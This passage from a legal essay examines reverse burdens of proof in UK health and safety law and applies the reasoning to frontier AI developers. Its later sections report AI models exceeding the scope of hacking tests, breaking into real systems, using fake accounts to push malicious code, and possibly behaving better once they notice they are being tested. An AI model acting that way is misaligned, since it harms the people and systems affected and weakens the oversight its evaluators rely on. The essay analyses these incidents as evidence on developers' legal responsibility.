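The purpose of the Act does little to justify keeping the reverse burden after prison became possible, because that purpose was the same in 2008 as in 2002. The possible punishment had increased, and Lord Nicholls had said in *Johnstone* that a heavier sentence calls for a more compelling reason. If the reasons stayed the same while the sentence rose, the burden could remain proportionate only if those reasons had been more than strong enough in 2002. Perhaps they were. But *Davies* had treated the absence of prison as important, and Lord Hope had just cast doubt on another of its five grounds without explaining why the remaining three were enough.

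His comparison with *Johnstone* supports him better. The traders in that case faced up to ten years in prison, and the House of Lords still accepted a legal burden. The Court of Appeal had done the same in the knife case *Matthews*, where the maximum was two years, as it now is under the 1974 Act. So the risk of prison does not rule out a reverse burden. The burden in section 40 could still be unacceptable, since the Lords read down the one in *Reference No 4 of 2002*, where the maximum was ten years, as in *Johnstone*.

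*Don't mention rights*, the New Zealand commentary, praised Lord Hope's approach as "almost casual", because courts applying a bill of rights usually go through a much more intricate exercise. His treatment may have been brief partly because the appellants' main argument was about something else. According to SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, their barrister used the presumption of innocence to argue that prosecutors must identify particular failures. That is a complaint about notice, and a court could accept it and still leave the defendant with a legal burden.

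### The care home case

In 2015, two carers were bathing a resident of a nursing home when scalding water entered the bath. It burned her legs so badly that she died. Prosecutors charged the company that owned the home (AH Ltd in the judgment) with failing in its duty under section 3, and one of its directors, Mr SJ, under section 37. Both pleaded not guilty.

The prosecution said the home could have avoided the death by fitting and maintaining thermostatic mixer valves, which blend hot and cold water to a safe temperature, on its baths, showers and sinks. The bath did have a valve, but the prosecution said it was the wrong type, unserviced and defective. The prosecution also alleged that staff had too little training and supervision.

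Before the trial, both sides asked the judge, Mrs Justice Thornton, to rule on who had to prove reasonable practicability. She ruled for the prosecution in February 2021, and the defendants asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge her ruling.

Jamas Hodivala, the company's barrister, argued on four grounds that *Davies* was wrong. He first argued that reasonable practicability is an element of the offence, not a defence to it. He relied on *Attorney General v Lee Kwong-kut*, a 1993 appeal from Hong Kong, in which Lord Woolf said that an exception is easier to justify if the prosecution still has to prove the essential ingredients of the crime. Hodivala said that Lord Justice Tuckey had skipped this analysis in *Davies* and deferred too much to Parliament.

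Lord Justice Tuckey had accepted that section 40 cut into the presumption of innocence, so even if the company had won this point, the court would still have had to decide whether the state could justify it. But after *Chargot*, Lord Woolf's test made the rule harder for the prosecution to justify, because if an injury is usually enough to show that there was a risk, the most important issue left in the trial may be the one the defendant has to prove.

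Hodivala's complaint that the court in *Davies* went on to call this element a "defence" added little, but his criticism of the word "regulatory" was more substantial. The court had given weight to the view that health and safety offences are regulatory and not truly criminal. Hodivala called the distinction arbitrary, as many scholars do, and cited a 2010 Law Commission paper that described it as "familiar but misleading". He also cited *Wright*, the hunting case, in which the High Court had refused to weaken the presumption of innocence just because an offence looked minor.

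Hodivala's best point under this heading was probably about *Johnstone*. The trader in that case had to prove what he believed, and on what grounds. Hodivala accepted that it can be proportionate to put the burden on a defendant who pleads ignorance while carrying on a regulated business. But section 40 concerns an objective state of affairs. Whether a care home could reasonably have fitted a better valve does not depend on what its owner believed, and an engineer called by either side can help a jury decide. This difference bears directly on the comparison Lord Hope had relied on.

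The fourth reason was that prosecutors no longer need the help. HSE has wide powers to investigate, and Hodivala pointed to the volume of prosecution material in this case, as well as the usual expert evidence. Under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, juries may also sometimes draw conclusions from a defendant's silence under questioning or at trial, which they could not do in 1974. Hodivala said that similar reasoning had led the Court of Appeal to reconsider a reverse burden in corruption law in *R v Webster* (2010).

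The care home case was a good example of this. The prosecution had already identified the device it thought the home needed, the faults in the existing one and the training staff should have had, so it could probably have taken on the legal burden without much difficulty. That would be harder to say of a death like Shaun Riley's on the building site, where nobody knew why the truck had overturned, and Hodivala's argument had to work for those cases too.

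### What the director added

John Cooper, for Mr SJ, adopted all of this and added that his client, unlike the company, could go to prison, which was not possible when the court decided *Davies*.

He also argued that HSE inspectors now issue notices of contravention, and must first be satisfied that reasonably practicable measures were not in place, implying that a prosecutor could prove the same thing. The court saw little relevance in this, because HSE can prosecute without issuing a notice. It could have added that an inspector's opinion falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

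### Why the Court of Appeal refused permission

Giving the judgment on 16 March 2021, Lord Justice Bean called the criticisms of *Davies* elegant and carefully argued, but his "short and simple answer" was that the House of Lords had expressly approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. Parliament had passed the 2008 Act before that decision, and it had not changed the Lords' minds. Neither a trial judge nor the Court of Appeal was therefore free to say that *Davies* was wrong.

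A court's remarks bind lower courts only if they were necessary to its decision, and lawyers call other remarks obiter. Lord Justice Bean accepted that Lord Hope's approval might have been obiter "in the limited sense" that the main legal question in *Chargot* was slightly different, but he still called the approval clear and binding. Green goes further and says that the appellant in *Chargot* had raised the same human rights point and lost.

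The Court of Appeal's position is defensible. Lord Hope was deciding whether his whole reading of the Act was proportionate, including his view that prosecutors need not specify the employer's failures. That reading depends on the employer bearing the burden under section 40, so his approval of *Davies* was more than an aside. His comment about prison is easier to separate from the result, because no defendant in *Chargot* could have been jailed.

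The court refused permission to appeal and described Mrs Justice Thornton's ruling as "unarguably correct". It said there was nothing disproportionate about section 40, but gave no reasons beyond *Chargot*. So it did not decide whether a legal burden is still necessary now that prosecutors have more evidence and can use a defendant's silence, whether the comparison with *Johnstone* works for an objective question, or how much the risk of prison should count. An appeal court could accept the authority of *Chargot* and still find that Lord Hope left those questions largely unanswered in his two sentences.

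### Is the case stronger for an individual?

A company convicted of breaching a general duty loses money and reputation. The average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 in 2019/20, according to Green. An individual can be imprisoned, so on punishment alone Mr SJ had a better argument than his company.

But a director has some protection that the company lacks, because the prosecution must make the jury sure of the director's consent, connivance or neglect. If it alleges that Mr SJ neglected to have the valves serviced, a jury that is sure he should have done so will rarely doubt that servicing them was reasonably practicable. Proving neglect therefore puts much of the ordinary burden of proof back on the prosecution. Consent may not have this effect, because a director who knew how the home was run and agreed to it might be convicted even if the jury had real doubts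 about whether the company could reasonably have run it more safely.

The possibility of prison is the strongest argument against the reverse burden when the defendant is somebody like Davies, who employed people in his own name and was himself tried under section 3. Such a defendant could go to prison if he failed to meet the reverse burden, and the prosecution would not have to prove any neglect on his part. A sole trader is also less likely than a large company to have safety staff, written assessments or money for an expert.

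A court could try to protect individuals by reading down section 40 only for them. That would be awkward in a case like *AH Ltd*, because the jury would have to answer the same question about the same valve under two burdens of proof, one for the company and one for its director. It would be simpler where a sole trader was the only defendant.

### Who could reopen the question?

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the UK's highest court in 2009, can depart from the Lords' earlier decisions. The defendant in *AH Ltd* could not appeal to it, because the Supreme Court cannot hear a criminal appeal when the Court of Appeal has refused permission. A future defendant would first have to persuade the Court of Appeal to hear an appeal that would almost certainly fail there because of *Chargot*. The Court of Appeal would then have to certify that the case raises a point of law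 of general public importance.

A defendant who had tried every route in the UK could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which would ask whether section 40 stays within the "reasonable limits" it described in *Salabiaku*. A ruling against the UK would not itself quash the conviction or overrule *Chargot*, but it would pressure the Supreme Court or Parliament to act. Parliament could make the burden evidential without waiting for a court, as it did for several terrorism defences in 2000.

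## Does choosing a regulated activity justify bearing the burden?

Nobody made David Davies run a plant hire firm. The Court of Appeal gave that as one of its reasons for making him prove that he could not reasonably have done more, and since *Chargot* and the arrival of prison sentences weakened some of the others, it matters more than it did in 2002. Lawyers call the reasoning the licensing argument. It runs roughly as follows:

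1. Some activities are lawful and useful but put other people in danger.
2. The state allows them, subject to rules.
3. People can choose whether to take part, and those who do usually hope to make money.
4. By taking part, they accept the rules.
5. One of the rules may be that, if they expose someone to danger, they must prove they did enough to prevent it.

Most people would accept that a business has to follow the safety rules of its trade, but it is much less obvious that by entering the trade it also agrees to prove its own innocence.

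### From a rented house to a travel company

In *Sweet v Parsley*, a woman had sublet rooms in a house that she visited about once a week. Police found signs that people had been smoking cannabis there. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, although she had not known about the smoking. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in January 1969.

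Lord Diplock said a court might read an offence more strictly if the law regulates an activity that may endanger the public and people can choose whether to take part, because Parliament may have meant to impose "a higher duty of care on those who choose to participate". He was talking about how much care people owe, and did not say that they should have to prove they had taken it.

Lord Reid raised the burden of proof separately. He thought that convicting people who were in no way to blame was a public scandal, and that making defendants prove they had no criminal intention would at least avoid it. He was a little surprised that Parliament had not done this more often. He therefore favoured the reverse burden because it was more lenient than convicting people whatever they knew, and his reasoning did not depend on what the defendant had chosen.

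Choosing an activity is a poor reason for punishing someone who can't control the danger. The landlady had chosen to let rooms and collected rent for them, but Lord Reid pointed out that even "the greatest vigilance" cannot stop tenants from smoking in their own rooms.

The Canadian courts combined the two ideas. In *R v Sault Ste Marie*, a 1978 water pollution case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that someone accused of a regulatory offence could avoid conviction by proving reasonable care. After Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects the presumption of innocence, the court had to decide whether that rule was still valid. The question arose in *R v Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991), in which prosecutors had charged a travel company with five counts of false or misleading advertising. An individual convicted of the same offence could go to prison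 for five years.

The rule survived by five votes to four. Libman, a judge, reviewed the opinions two decades later in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?* Justice Cory gave two reasons for treating regulatory offences differently. The first was that the public, especially its most vulnerable members, depends on regulation for protection. The second was the licensing argument. An ordinary criminal trial, he said, asks whether the accused chose to do what the charge alleges. In a regulatory case, the law assumes that the defendant chose to enter the regulated field, and the defendant must accept the responsibility to the public that comes with it.

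Only one other judge joined Justice Cory in finding that the reverse burden did not breach the presumption of innocence. The other three judges in the majority thought there was a breach but that it was justified. Justice Iacobucci, writing for them, also relied on the defendant's choice to enter a regulated activity, and on the fact that defendants usually hold the relevant information.

Paragraph 25 of *Davies* uses very similar language. Duty-holders are not "unengaged or disinterested members of the public", and by operating in a regulated field they "must be taken to have accepted the regulatory controls that go with it". The court thought it fair that, once the prosecution has shown that the safety standard was not met, whoever created or controls the risk should have to show that they could not reasonably have done more.

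### Glover's presumption

Glover also wants to use this argument to decide which offences count as regulatory. Courts usually ask how much stigma an offence carries, which he thinks is unreliable. He cites a 1910 case about the sale of unfit meat, and asks whether anyone would say that no blame attached to the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Asking whether the offence carries a prison sentence has not worked any better. In the late 1990s, one English court held that using a radio station without a licence was "truly criminal" because the maximum sentence was two years, while another held that selling a lottery ticket to a child was not, although the maximum was the same.

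*Regulatory offences and reverse burdens* (Glover, 2007) proposes a test to resolve the inconsistent case law. Under this test, an offence is regulatory if it concerns a lawful activity that the defendant voluntarily engaged in and that presents a serious risk to public health or safety. A court should then normally presume that a reverse burden is justified, though the defendant could still argue that it isn't.

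The word "lawful" helps answer an objection Lord Justice Clarke had made in *Sheldrake*, that public protection can't be what makes an offence regulatory because nearly all criminal law protects the public. Glover replies that regulatory offences protect people from the side effects of things we want others to be able to do. A drug courier like Lambert therefore falls outside the test. So does someone who watches television without a licence, since this endangers nobody, although Glover accepts that the offence is regulatory in the everyday sense.

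The test fits section 40 easily, and it also fits the later hunting case, *Wright*, because the hunting ban protects foxes rather than the public. It fits *Johnstone* less well. Glover brings trade mark offences within his test partly because counterfeit goods can be unsafe, but Robert Johnstone was selling bootleg compact discs, which pose no safety risk.

Courts are also unlikely to adopt Glover's presumption, because it comes close to the kind of rule of thumb that Lord Bingham rejected in *Sheldrake*. The presumption would make results easier to predict by giving the defendant's choice of activity more weight than any other factor, but it is doubtful that this choice deserves so much weight.

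### Is the acceptance real?

Courts tend to say that someone "must be taken to have accepted" a rule when that person has not accepted it in any ordinary sense. An applicant for a shotgun certificate signs a form, but an employer becomes subject to section 40 just by hiring somebody, and most employers have probably never heard of the section.

Justice Cory's own limit on the argument suggests that it is better understood as requiring fair warning rather than actual consent. He said the argument covers conduct dangerous enough to alert a reasonable person that the law probably regulates it, but not conduct "so mundane and apparently harmless" that nobody would wonder whether it was regulated. Someone who hires out diggers should expect strict safety rules, can find out what they are, and can keep the records needed to answer a charge.

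Fair warning is a real benefit, but it can't justify every rule. If Parliament announced that shopkeepers must disprove every allegation of selling stolen goods, they would have plenty of warning, but the rule would still need defending. The argument is also circular if it relies only on people having accepted the burden by choosing the activity, because the court has to decide whether Parliament may impose that burden as a condition of the activity.

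The *Wholesale Travel* judges, including those who relied on the licensing argument, did not think that entering a market meant accepting every term. They struck down another part of the same defence, which required advertisers to correct errors promptly and notify the people affected, because a company that proved it had taken proper care over an advertisement could still have been convicted for being slow to correct it.

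A more basic objection comes from what Tollefson (1991), in *Ideologies Clashing*, calls classical liberalism, which holds that the state may punish people only after proving that they freely chose to break a rule. Davies chose to hire out machinery, but he did not thereby choose to leave a man standing behind a reversing digger. If this objection is right, it would also count against punishing carelessness, whoever has to prove it, and few people would want safety law to stop doing that.

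### A burden of proof, or only a stricter duty?

Even if the acceptance is real enough, it may justify only a higher standard of care, which is what Lord Diplock used it to justify. The 1974 Act already imposes such a standard through the *Edwards* test. A company can accept that standard and still reasonably expect the prosecution to prove a breach.

Driving shows that a reverse burden does not follow from being licensed. Glover considers driving an ideal case for his approach, because drivers literally hold licences. They choose a dangerous activity, need the state's permission and have to meet a demanding standard. Yet the ordinary burden of proof applies to the most important driving offences. Prosecutors have to prove that a driver was dangerous or careless, as the company's barrister told the Court of Appeal in *AH Ltd*. Something else has to explain why employers bear a reverse burden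 when drivers accused of carelessness don't.

One possible explanation is that somebody has to bear the risk of a wrong verdict. When the evidence is unclear, a court will sometimes convict a careful business or acquit a careless one, and the burden of proof affects which mistake it makes more often. In the 1910 meat case, Lord Justice Farwell decided that the butcher, rather than the public, should take the risk of the meat being bad. *Regulatory Offences and Corporate Crime*, a Canadian legal text, applies similar reasoning to proof, arguing that if someone has entered a regulated field and caused a prohibited result, acquitting them because of a mere reasonable doubt about negligence is itself a danger to the public.

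This is the most persuasive form of the argument because it connects the choice to the burden. The business created the danger and expected to profit from it, while the people at risk often had no say. If nobody can tell whether a further precaution was feasible, it seems fairer for the business to lose the case than for those people to go unprotected.

How fair the reverse burden is depends on the penalty. A company can treat a mistaken fine as a cost of doing business, but nobody can treat a mistaken prison sentence that way. Chief Justice Lamer, who led the dissenters in *Wholesale Travel*, said that "sending the innocent to jail is too high a price". He would have let Parliament keep the reverse burden if it gave up imprisonment, or keep imprisonment if the defendant only had to raise a doubt.

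### Sole traders, directors and employees

The argument therefore works best for companies. Horder (2014), in *Bureaucratic 'Criminal' Law*, also argues that companies can be treated differently from individuals because they lack the capacity for emotional suffering, dignity and autonomy that limits what the state may do to individuals. He is defending regulatory criminal law generally, but the point also applies to burdens of proof, and it doesn't depend on the company having accepted the burden.

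A self-employed roofer with one assistant is in a much weaker position. The roofer could have chosen other work, but almost any business that employs people has duties under the 1974 Act, so the realistic way to avoid them is to work for somebody else. The profits are small, and a conviction could mean prison. The roofer did choose the work, but that is a weak reason to imprison someone who the jury thinks may have done everything reasonable.

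Libman proposes a compromise for Canada. Prosecutors who want a prison sentence would have to say so before the trial and prove a guilty mind, but in other cases they could still rely on the reverse burden. A milder version would suit section 40, where the prosecution could take on the burden of proving reasonable practicability whenever it sought prison for an individual. Canada's Supreme Court has not moved in this direction. *Newest word in regulatory offences* discusses a 2023 workplace safety case against the city of Greater Sudbury. The court still classed the breach as a strict liability offence, which requires the defendant to prove it took due care, even though offenders can go to prison.

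Directors fall somewhere in between. An engineer promoted to the board accepted the job, but may have had little say in whether the company took on dangerous work and may receive only a salary. Section 37 partly allows for this by requiring the prosecution to prove the director's own part in the offence. Ordinary employees don't run the business or take its profits, and the reverse burden does not apply to their duty under section 7. The reverse burden falls roughly where the licensing argument would justify it, whether or not Parliament had that argument in mind.

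### Does frontier AI development fit?

The argument from choice fits frontier AI developers better than most employers. They chose to train powerful models and sell access to them. A large developer could instead stop at a less capable model or stay out of the British market, whereas a roofer can hardly avoid being subject to safety law.

Frontier developers would also struggle to use Justice Cory's limit. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A developer that has called for licensing can't easily say that regulation took it by surprise. Competition doesn't make entering the field much less of a choice. A developer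 may believe that a less careful rival would build the same model anyway, but it still chooses to build its own, just as a haulage firm with reckless competitors chooses to run its own lorries.

Britain has no licence or dedicated statute for developing AI models. The lack of a statute matters more than the lack of a licence, since section 40 applied to HTM even though it needed no licence to move lighting towers at roadworks. A developer can't have accepted terms that don't exist, so the argument can't justify a burden on anyone until Parliament passes a statute. After that, a company that started another training run would be choosing to do so under the new rules. It would be much harder to say that the company had accepted those rules for a model it had released years earlier, particularly if anyone could download the model and the company couldn't recall the copies.

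Those downloads raise a further problem. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that other people can run and modify the models. A student who adjusts one to suggest recipes is doing something about as mundane as what Justice Cory had in mind, and has not chosen a dangerous trade. Someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards so that it will help with biological weapons should expect legal scrutiny. Both have modified an open model, so a rule covering everyone who does that would include people to whom the licensing argument doesn't apply.

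The original developer is a harder case. The court in *Davies* described a duty-holder "who has created or is in control of the risk", and a company that publishes its weights has helped create a risk it no longer controls. Like the landlady in *Sweet v Parsley*, who couldn't watch what her tenants did in their rooms, the company can't watch what others do with its model. But unlike her, it knew beforehand that it could never take back what it handed over. Because the company itself decided to publish, that is the decision it could fairly have to justify.

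## Does knowing more than the regulator justify bearing the burden?

A company on trial for a safety offence usually knows much more than the regulator about how it ran its business, and the court in *Davies* relied on that about as heavily as on the company's choice to enter the business. But section 40 is mainly about what more the company could have done, and people often confuse knowing that with knowing what it did. A company knows which guards it fitted and whom it trained, though it may not know whether a different guard would have worked or what it would have cost.

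At trial, the two sides may agree on nearly everything the company did. The prosecution could have accepted everything Davies said about his shout and the flashing lights and still won, because the jury had to decide whether he should have done something else. He was no better placed than the jurors to judge that.

The Court of Appeal, summarising *Davies*, said that whether the defendant should have done more "will be judged objectively". The defendant's knowledge is therefore less useful than it sounds, because a company can know everything about its own factory and still be wrong about what was practicable there.

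Expert witnesses can often make up for what the regulator doesn't know. *An essential guide to the admissibility of expert evidence in regulatory prosecutions* (Green and Adams, 2025) explains that a criminal court allows expert opinion only on subjects that jurors could not properly understand without help. If jurors can judge a precaution for themselves, the company has no special knowledge of it, and if they can't, either side can normally hire an engineer.

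The company does know better than the regulator which alternatives it considered, why it dropped them, and how far a change would have disrupted production. That is a good reason to make it produce its evidence, but a weaker reason to convict it when the jury is unsure.

### The carrier's pheasants

The idea that whoever knows a fact should prove it is much older than safety law. *R v Turner*, an 1816 case that the Court of Appeal discussed in *R v Edwards*, concerned a carrier who had pheasants and hares in his possession. The game laws made that an offence unless he was qualified, for example by owning enough land. Mr Justice Bayley thought that if one side alleges a negative, and the matter is peculiarly within the knowledge of the side asserting the positive, that side should prove it. The carrier therefore had to show that he was qualified.

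This fits section 40 badly. Turner needed to prove one positive fact about himself, whereas an employer has to prove a negative, that no further reasonable precaution existed. The prosecution asserts the positive, that one did, so on Bayley's wording it would have the burden.

Later courts also refused to treat the principle as a general rule. In *R v Spurge* (1961), a driver accused of dangerous driving blamed his brakes. The Court of Criminal Appeal said that the burden of proof does not move to the accused just because the accused knows the facts best. Once there was evidence of a sudden defect, the prosecution had to disprove that explanation. (Spurge lost anyway, because he had known about the fault.)

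In *Shambhu Nath Mehra v State of Ajmer* (1956), India's Supreme Court considered a statute under which a party must prove facts "especially within the knowledge" of that party. The court explained that, taken literally, the statute would make everyone accused of murder prove their innocence, because nobody knows better than the accused whether they did it.

Knowing more about the facts than the prosecution isn't enough to put the burden of proof on the accused. It isn't necessary either, because Errington Edwards had to prove that he had a licence even though the police could have checked the register. In *Nimmo* and *Hunt*, ease of proof was only one of the factors judges used to interpret an unclear statute. Section 40 states clearly where the burden falls, so the defendant's knowledge matters only as a reason to think the rule fair and necessary.

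### When only the company understands the process

The better version of the argument in *Davies* concerns complicated, "and therefore potentially the most serious", cases in which only the defendant has the relevant expertise. It is about what more the defendant could have done, which is the question under section 40.

Suppose a chemical company invents a process and employs the only people who understand it. A reactor explodes, and the company's chemists say no other design would have worked. Nobody outside the company is qualified to contradict them. If the prosecution had to prove that a safer design was practicable, the company might escape conviction because its technology was so new.

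Few cases are like this, and Davies's was not one of them. The expertise argument justifies a reverse burden only for a small group of difficult cases, but the Act imposes one on everybody.

### How much can inspectors find out?

Even in the difficult cases, the regulator has considerable powers. Under section 20 of the 1974 Act, an inspector can enter premises, order a company to leave a machine untouched, take samples, copy documents and dismantle dangerous equipment. Inspectors can also make people answer questions. The prosecution can't use the answers against the person who gave them, but those answers may help it build a case against that person's employer. An inspector could, for instance, ask the chemical company's chief engineer which other designs the team had discussed.

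The company in *AH Ltd* argued that these powers were adequate. They are well suited to finding out what a company did, but less helpful for establishing what more it could have done. An inspector can seize an existing report, but can't make the company's chemists develop a safer process and then testify that it would have worked.

An evidential burden would deal with part of the remaining problem, because the company could not simply stay silent and the prosecution's expert could attack its account. But the company would need very little evidence to raise the issue and could choose which evidence to use.

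A duty to disclose would make that choice harder. Parliament could require companies to keep a record and give it to the regulator, showing which precautions they considered, what their tests found and why they rejected the alternatives. It could then place the legal burden only on a company that had failed to keep the record or had withheld it. This would fit the argument from knowledge better than section 40 does, because the burden would shift only when the company had kept its knowledge to itself. But if a company disclosed everything and the experts still disagreed, the prosecution would lose.

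### What outsiders see of an AI model

Frontier AI developers look much more like the inventive chemical company than like Davies. A developer holds the model's weights, training records, internal test results and incident logs. Outsiders can use the released product, but otherwise they mostly see what the developer shows them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a "massive information asymmetry" makes it hard for outside scientists to take part in discussions about safety standards.

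Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The arrangement was voluntary, and a developer that offers access can also decide how much to offer.

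The state can produce some evidence for itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The test gave the model real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October. So the developer is not the only one with relevant expertise. But the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, and an outside tester would normally need the developer's help to arrange that.

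A regulator might know more than a developer about which precautions are practicable. Cotra explains that social and legal barriers make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, which tend to leave out the practical details. An inspector with access to every leading developer could see that one already uses a method that another has called impossible.

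### METR reads a risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. In one section it argued that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed that section in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They did not yet have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says the review's conclusions did not change before publication.

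Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that were in the internal report but left out of the public one also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

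If a jury heard this evidence under a rule like section 40, after the prosecution had proved a risk, the best guess would help Anthropic. The standard would be the balance of probabilities, so evidence that falls far short of ruling out misalignment might still persuade the jury that the risk was low. The finding about monitoring would hurt Anthropic because it suggests an obvious further precaution, and Anthropic would have to prove that better monitoring was not reasonably practicable. It would have an advantage over the prosecution on that question, since it knows how its systems work and what a change would cost.

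METR had much deeper access when it reviewed the same report's section on the risks of AI automating research, because Anthropic gave it a private version and extensive unpublished data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so they don't show how much the extra access affected METR's conclusions. The public could not fully check the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

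A court could handle that kind of secrecy by hearing evidence in private or ordering disclosure to the other side's experts. It could do much less about ambiguous evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain what to make of it.

### When the developer doesn't know either

Developers sometimes don't even know what they themselves have done. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

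Another example concerns hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only when it was collecting records to share with METR and came across a set of transcripts the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No outsider could have run that search, but until Anthropic ran it, the company didn't know what its own evidence contained.

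If a developer doesn't know the facts because it didn't check the information it had, that is a good reason for it to bear the burden of proof, just as a factory owner who never reads the accident book can't complain that the facts were hard to prove.

The case is different when nobody knows how to find the answer. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that good test results may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the tests. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found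 Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being tested.

Other developers could copy the method if the improvement came from training, but it may be worthless as a precaution if the improvement came from the models noticing the test. A prosecutor would need to know which explanation is correct, and so would a defendant asked to prove what more it could have done.

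### Who should lose when nobody knows?

The argument that a developer should bear the burden because it knows more than the regulator fails where neither has the relevant knowledge. It may even favour the defendant. In *Reference No 4 of 2002*, the difficulty of proving inactivity helped persuade the House of Lords to read down a reverse burden. A developer could similarly argue that it is difficult to prove that no better safeguard existed for a model nobody fully understands.

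The developer could see before it trained or released the model that it would not be able to answer such questions. Unlike the regulator and the public, it could have chosen to wait, test for longer or release the model to fewer people. If it went ahead anyway, it is fairer for the company to bear the consequences of the uncertainty than for the people it put at risk. Whoever creates a danger, and is best placed to investigate it first, should lose if the answer is still missing at trial. The 1974 Act already contains something close to this principle. Under section 6, anyone who designs or makes equipment for use at work must carry out any research needed to discover the risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them.

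That supports a reverse burden against a company when more research would probably have helped. It is a poor reason to imprison an engineer or a director, who may have had no power to delay a release. If no amount of research would have helped, the question is whether anyone should have released the model. Parliament should answer that explicitly in the duty itself, because a jury can't sensibly answer it by deciding which side failed to prove its case.

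A developer that bore this burden would not lose every case in which nobody knows the answer. The prosecution must still prove a real risk, which is usually easy after an injury, as in *Chargot*, but may be very hard before anyone is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that a danger experts can't rule out is already a risk, since the Act covers the possibility of harm. But if the best independent reviewers thought the risk was probably low, a jury might well doubt that it was more than fanciful. The developer would then be acquitted without proving anything about its precautions.

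## What do critics say is wrong with reverse burdens in regulatory crime?

Academic critics of reverse burdens often start with how common they are. In 1996 the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Meredith Blake examined 540 offences triable in the Crown Court and found legal burdens or presumptions that worked against the defendant in 219 of them, or about 40%. They said that these appeared to violate the presumption of innocence. Lord Steyn cited the figures in *Lambert*.

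The survey shows that reverse burdens are common, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular one is unfair. Ashworth and Blake counted rules on the statute book, so an obscure offence counted as much as one that courts deal with every day. They also didn't account for whether each reverse burden was justified. Since the Human Rights Act, courts have often accepted that a reverse burden limits the presumption of innocence but upheld it as justified.

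Ashworth later looked at 39 offences created in 1997. According to Horder, 17 of them gave the accused a defence that the accused had to prove. Horder replies that many of the offences Parliament created in 1920 had similar features. He also distrusts the totals. A 1992 order on transporting animals, for example, separately required competent handlers, a certificate and a journey plan, and a critic could count these as one offence or several. The same is true of the general duties in the 1974 Act. Horder is right that a large number proves little, but the long history of such offences doesn't show that they are fair.

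In 1972, two years before Parliament passed section 40, the Criminal Law Revision Committee advised the Home Secretary against such rules, saying that nearly all burdens on defendants should be evidential. As Allen explains, the committee thought it wrong in principle for a jury to have to convict despite a reasonable doubt. According to Glover's *Codifying the Law on Evidential Burdens* (2008), it also feared that hearing about two standards of proof in one trial would confuse juries. That fear looks reasonable, since the 2026 survey by McKeown and colleagues suggests that jurors can misunderstand even one standard.

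Although Lord Scarman was a leading advocate of a bill of rights, he disagreed with the committee. *Pause for thought* (Glover, 2007) reports that he preferred legal burdens to evidential ones and said so in a letter while he chaired the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales.

The committee also thought that evidential burdens would solve the prosecution's problems just as well. Allen points out that people who say this are relying on intuition, because they have no figures on how cases end. If they are right, replacing section 40 with an evidential burden would make little difference to HSE or to defendants.

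### Offence or defence?

The criminal law scholar Glanville Williams thought there was little substance in the distinction between an offence and a defence. Some people use that distinction to defend reverse burdens, saying that the prosecution still has to prove the offence and the accused only has to prove a defence. Williams wrote in 1982 that the distinction depends largely on "the accidents of language, the convenience of legal drafting" and tradition.

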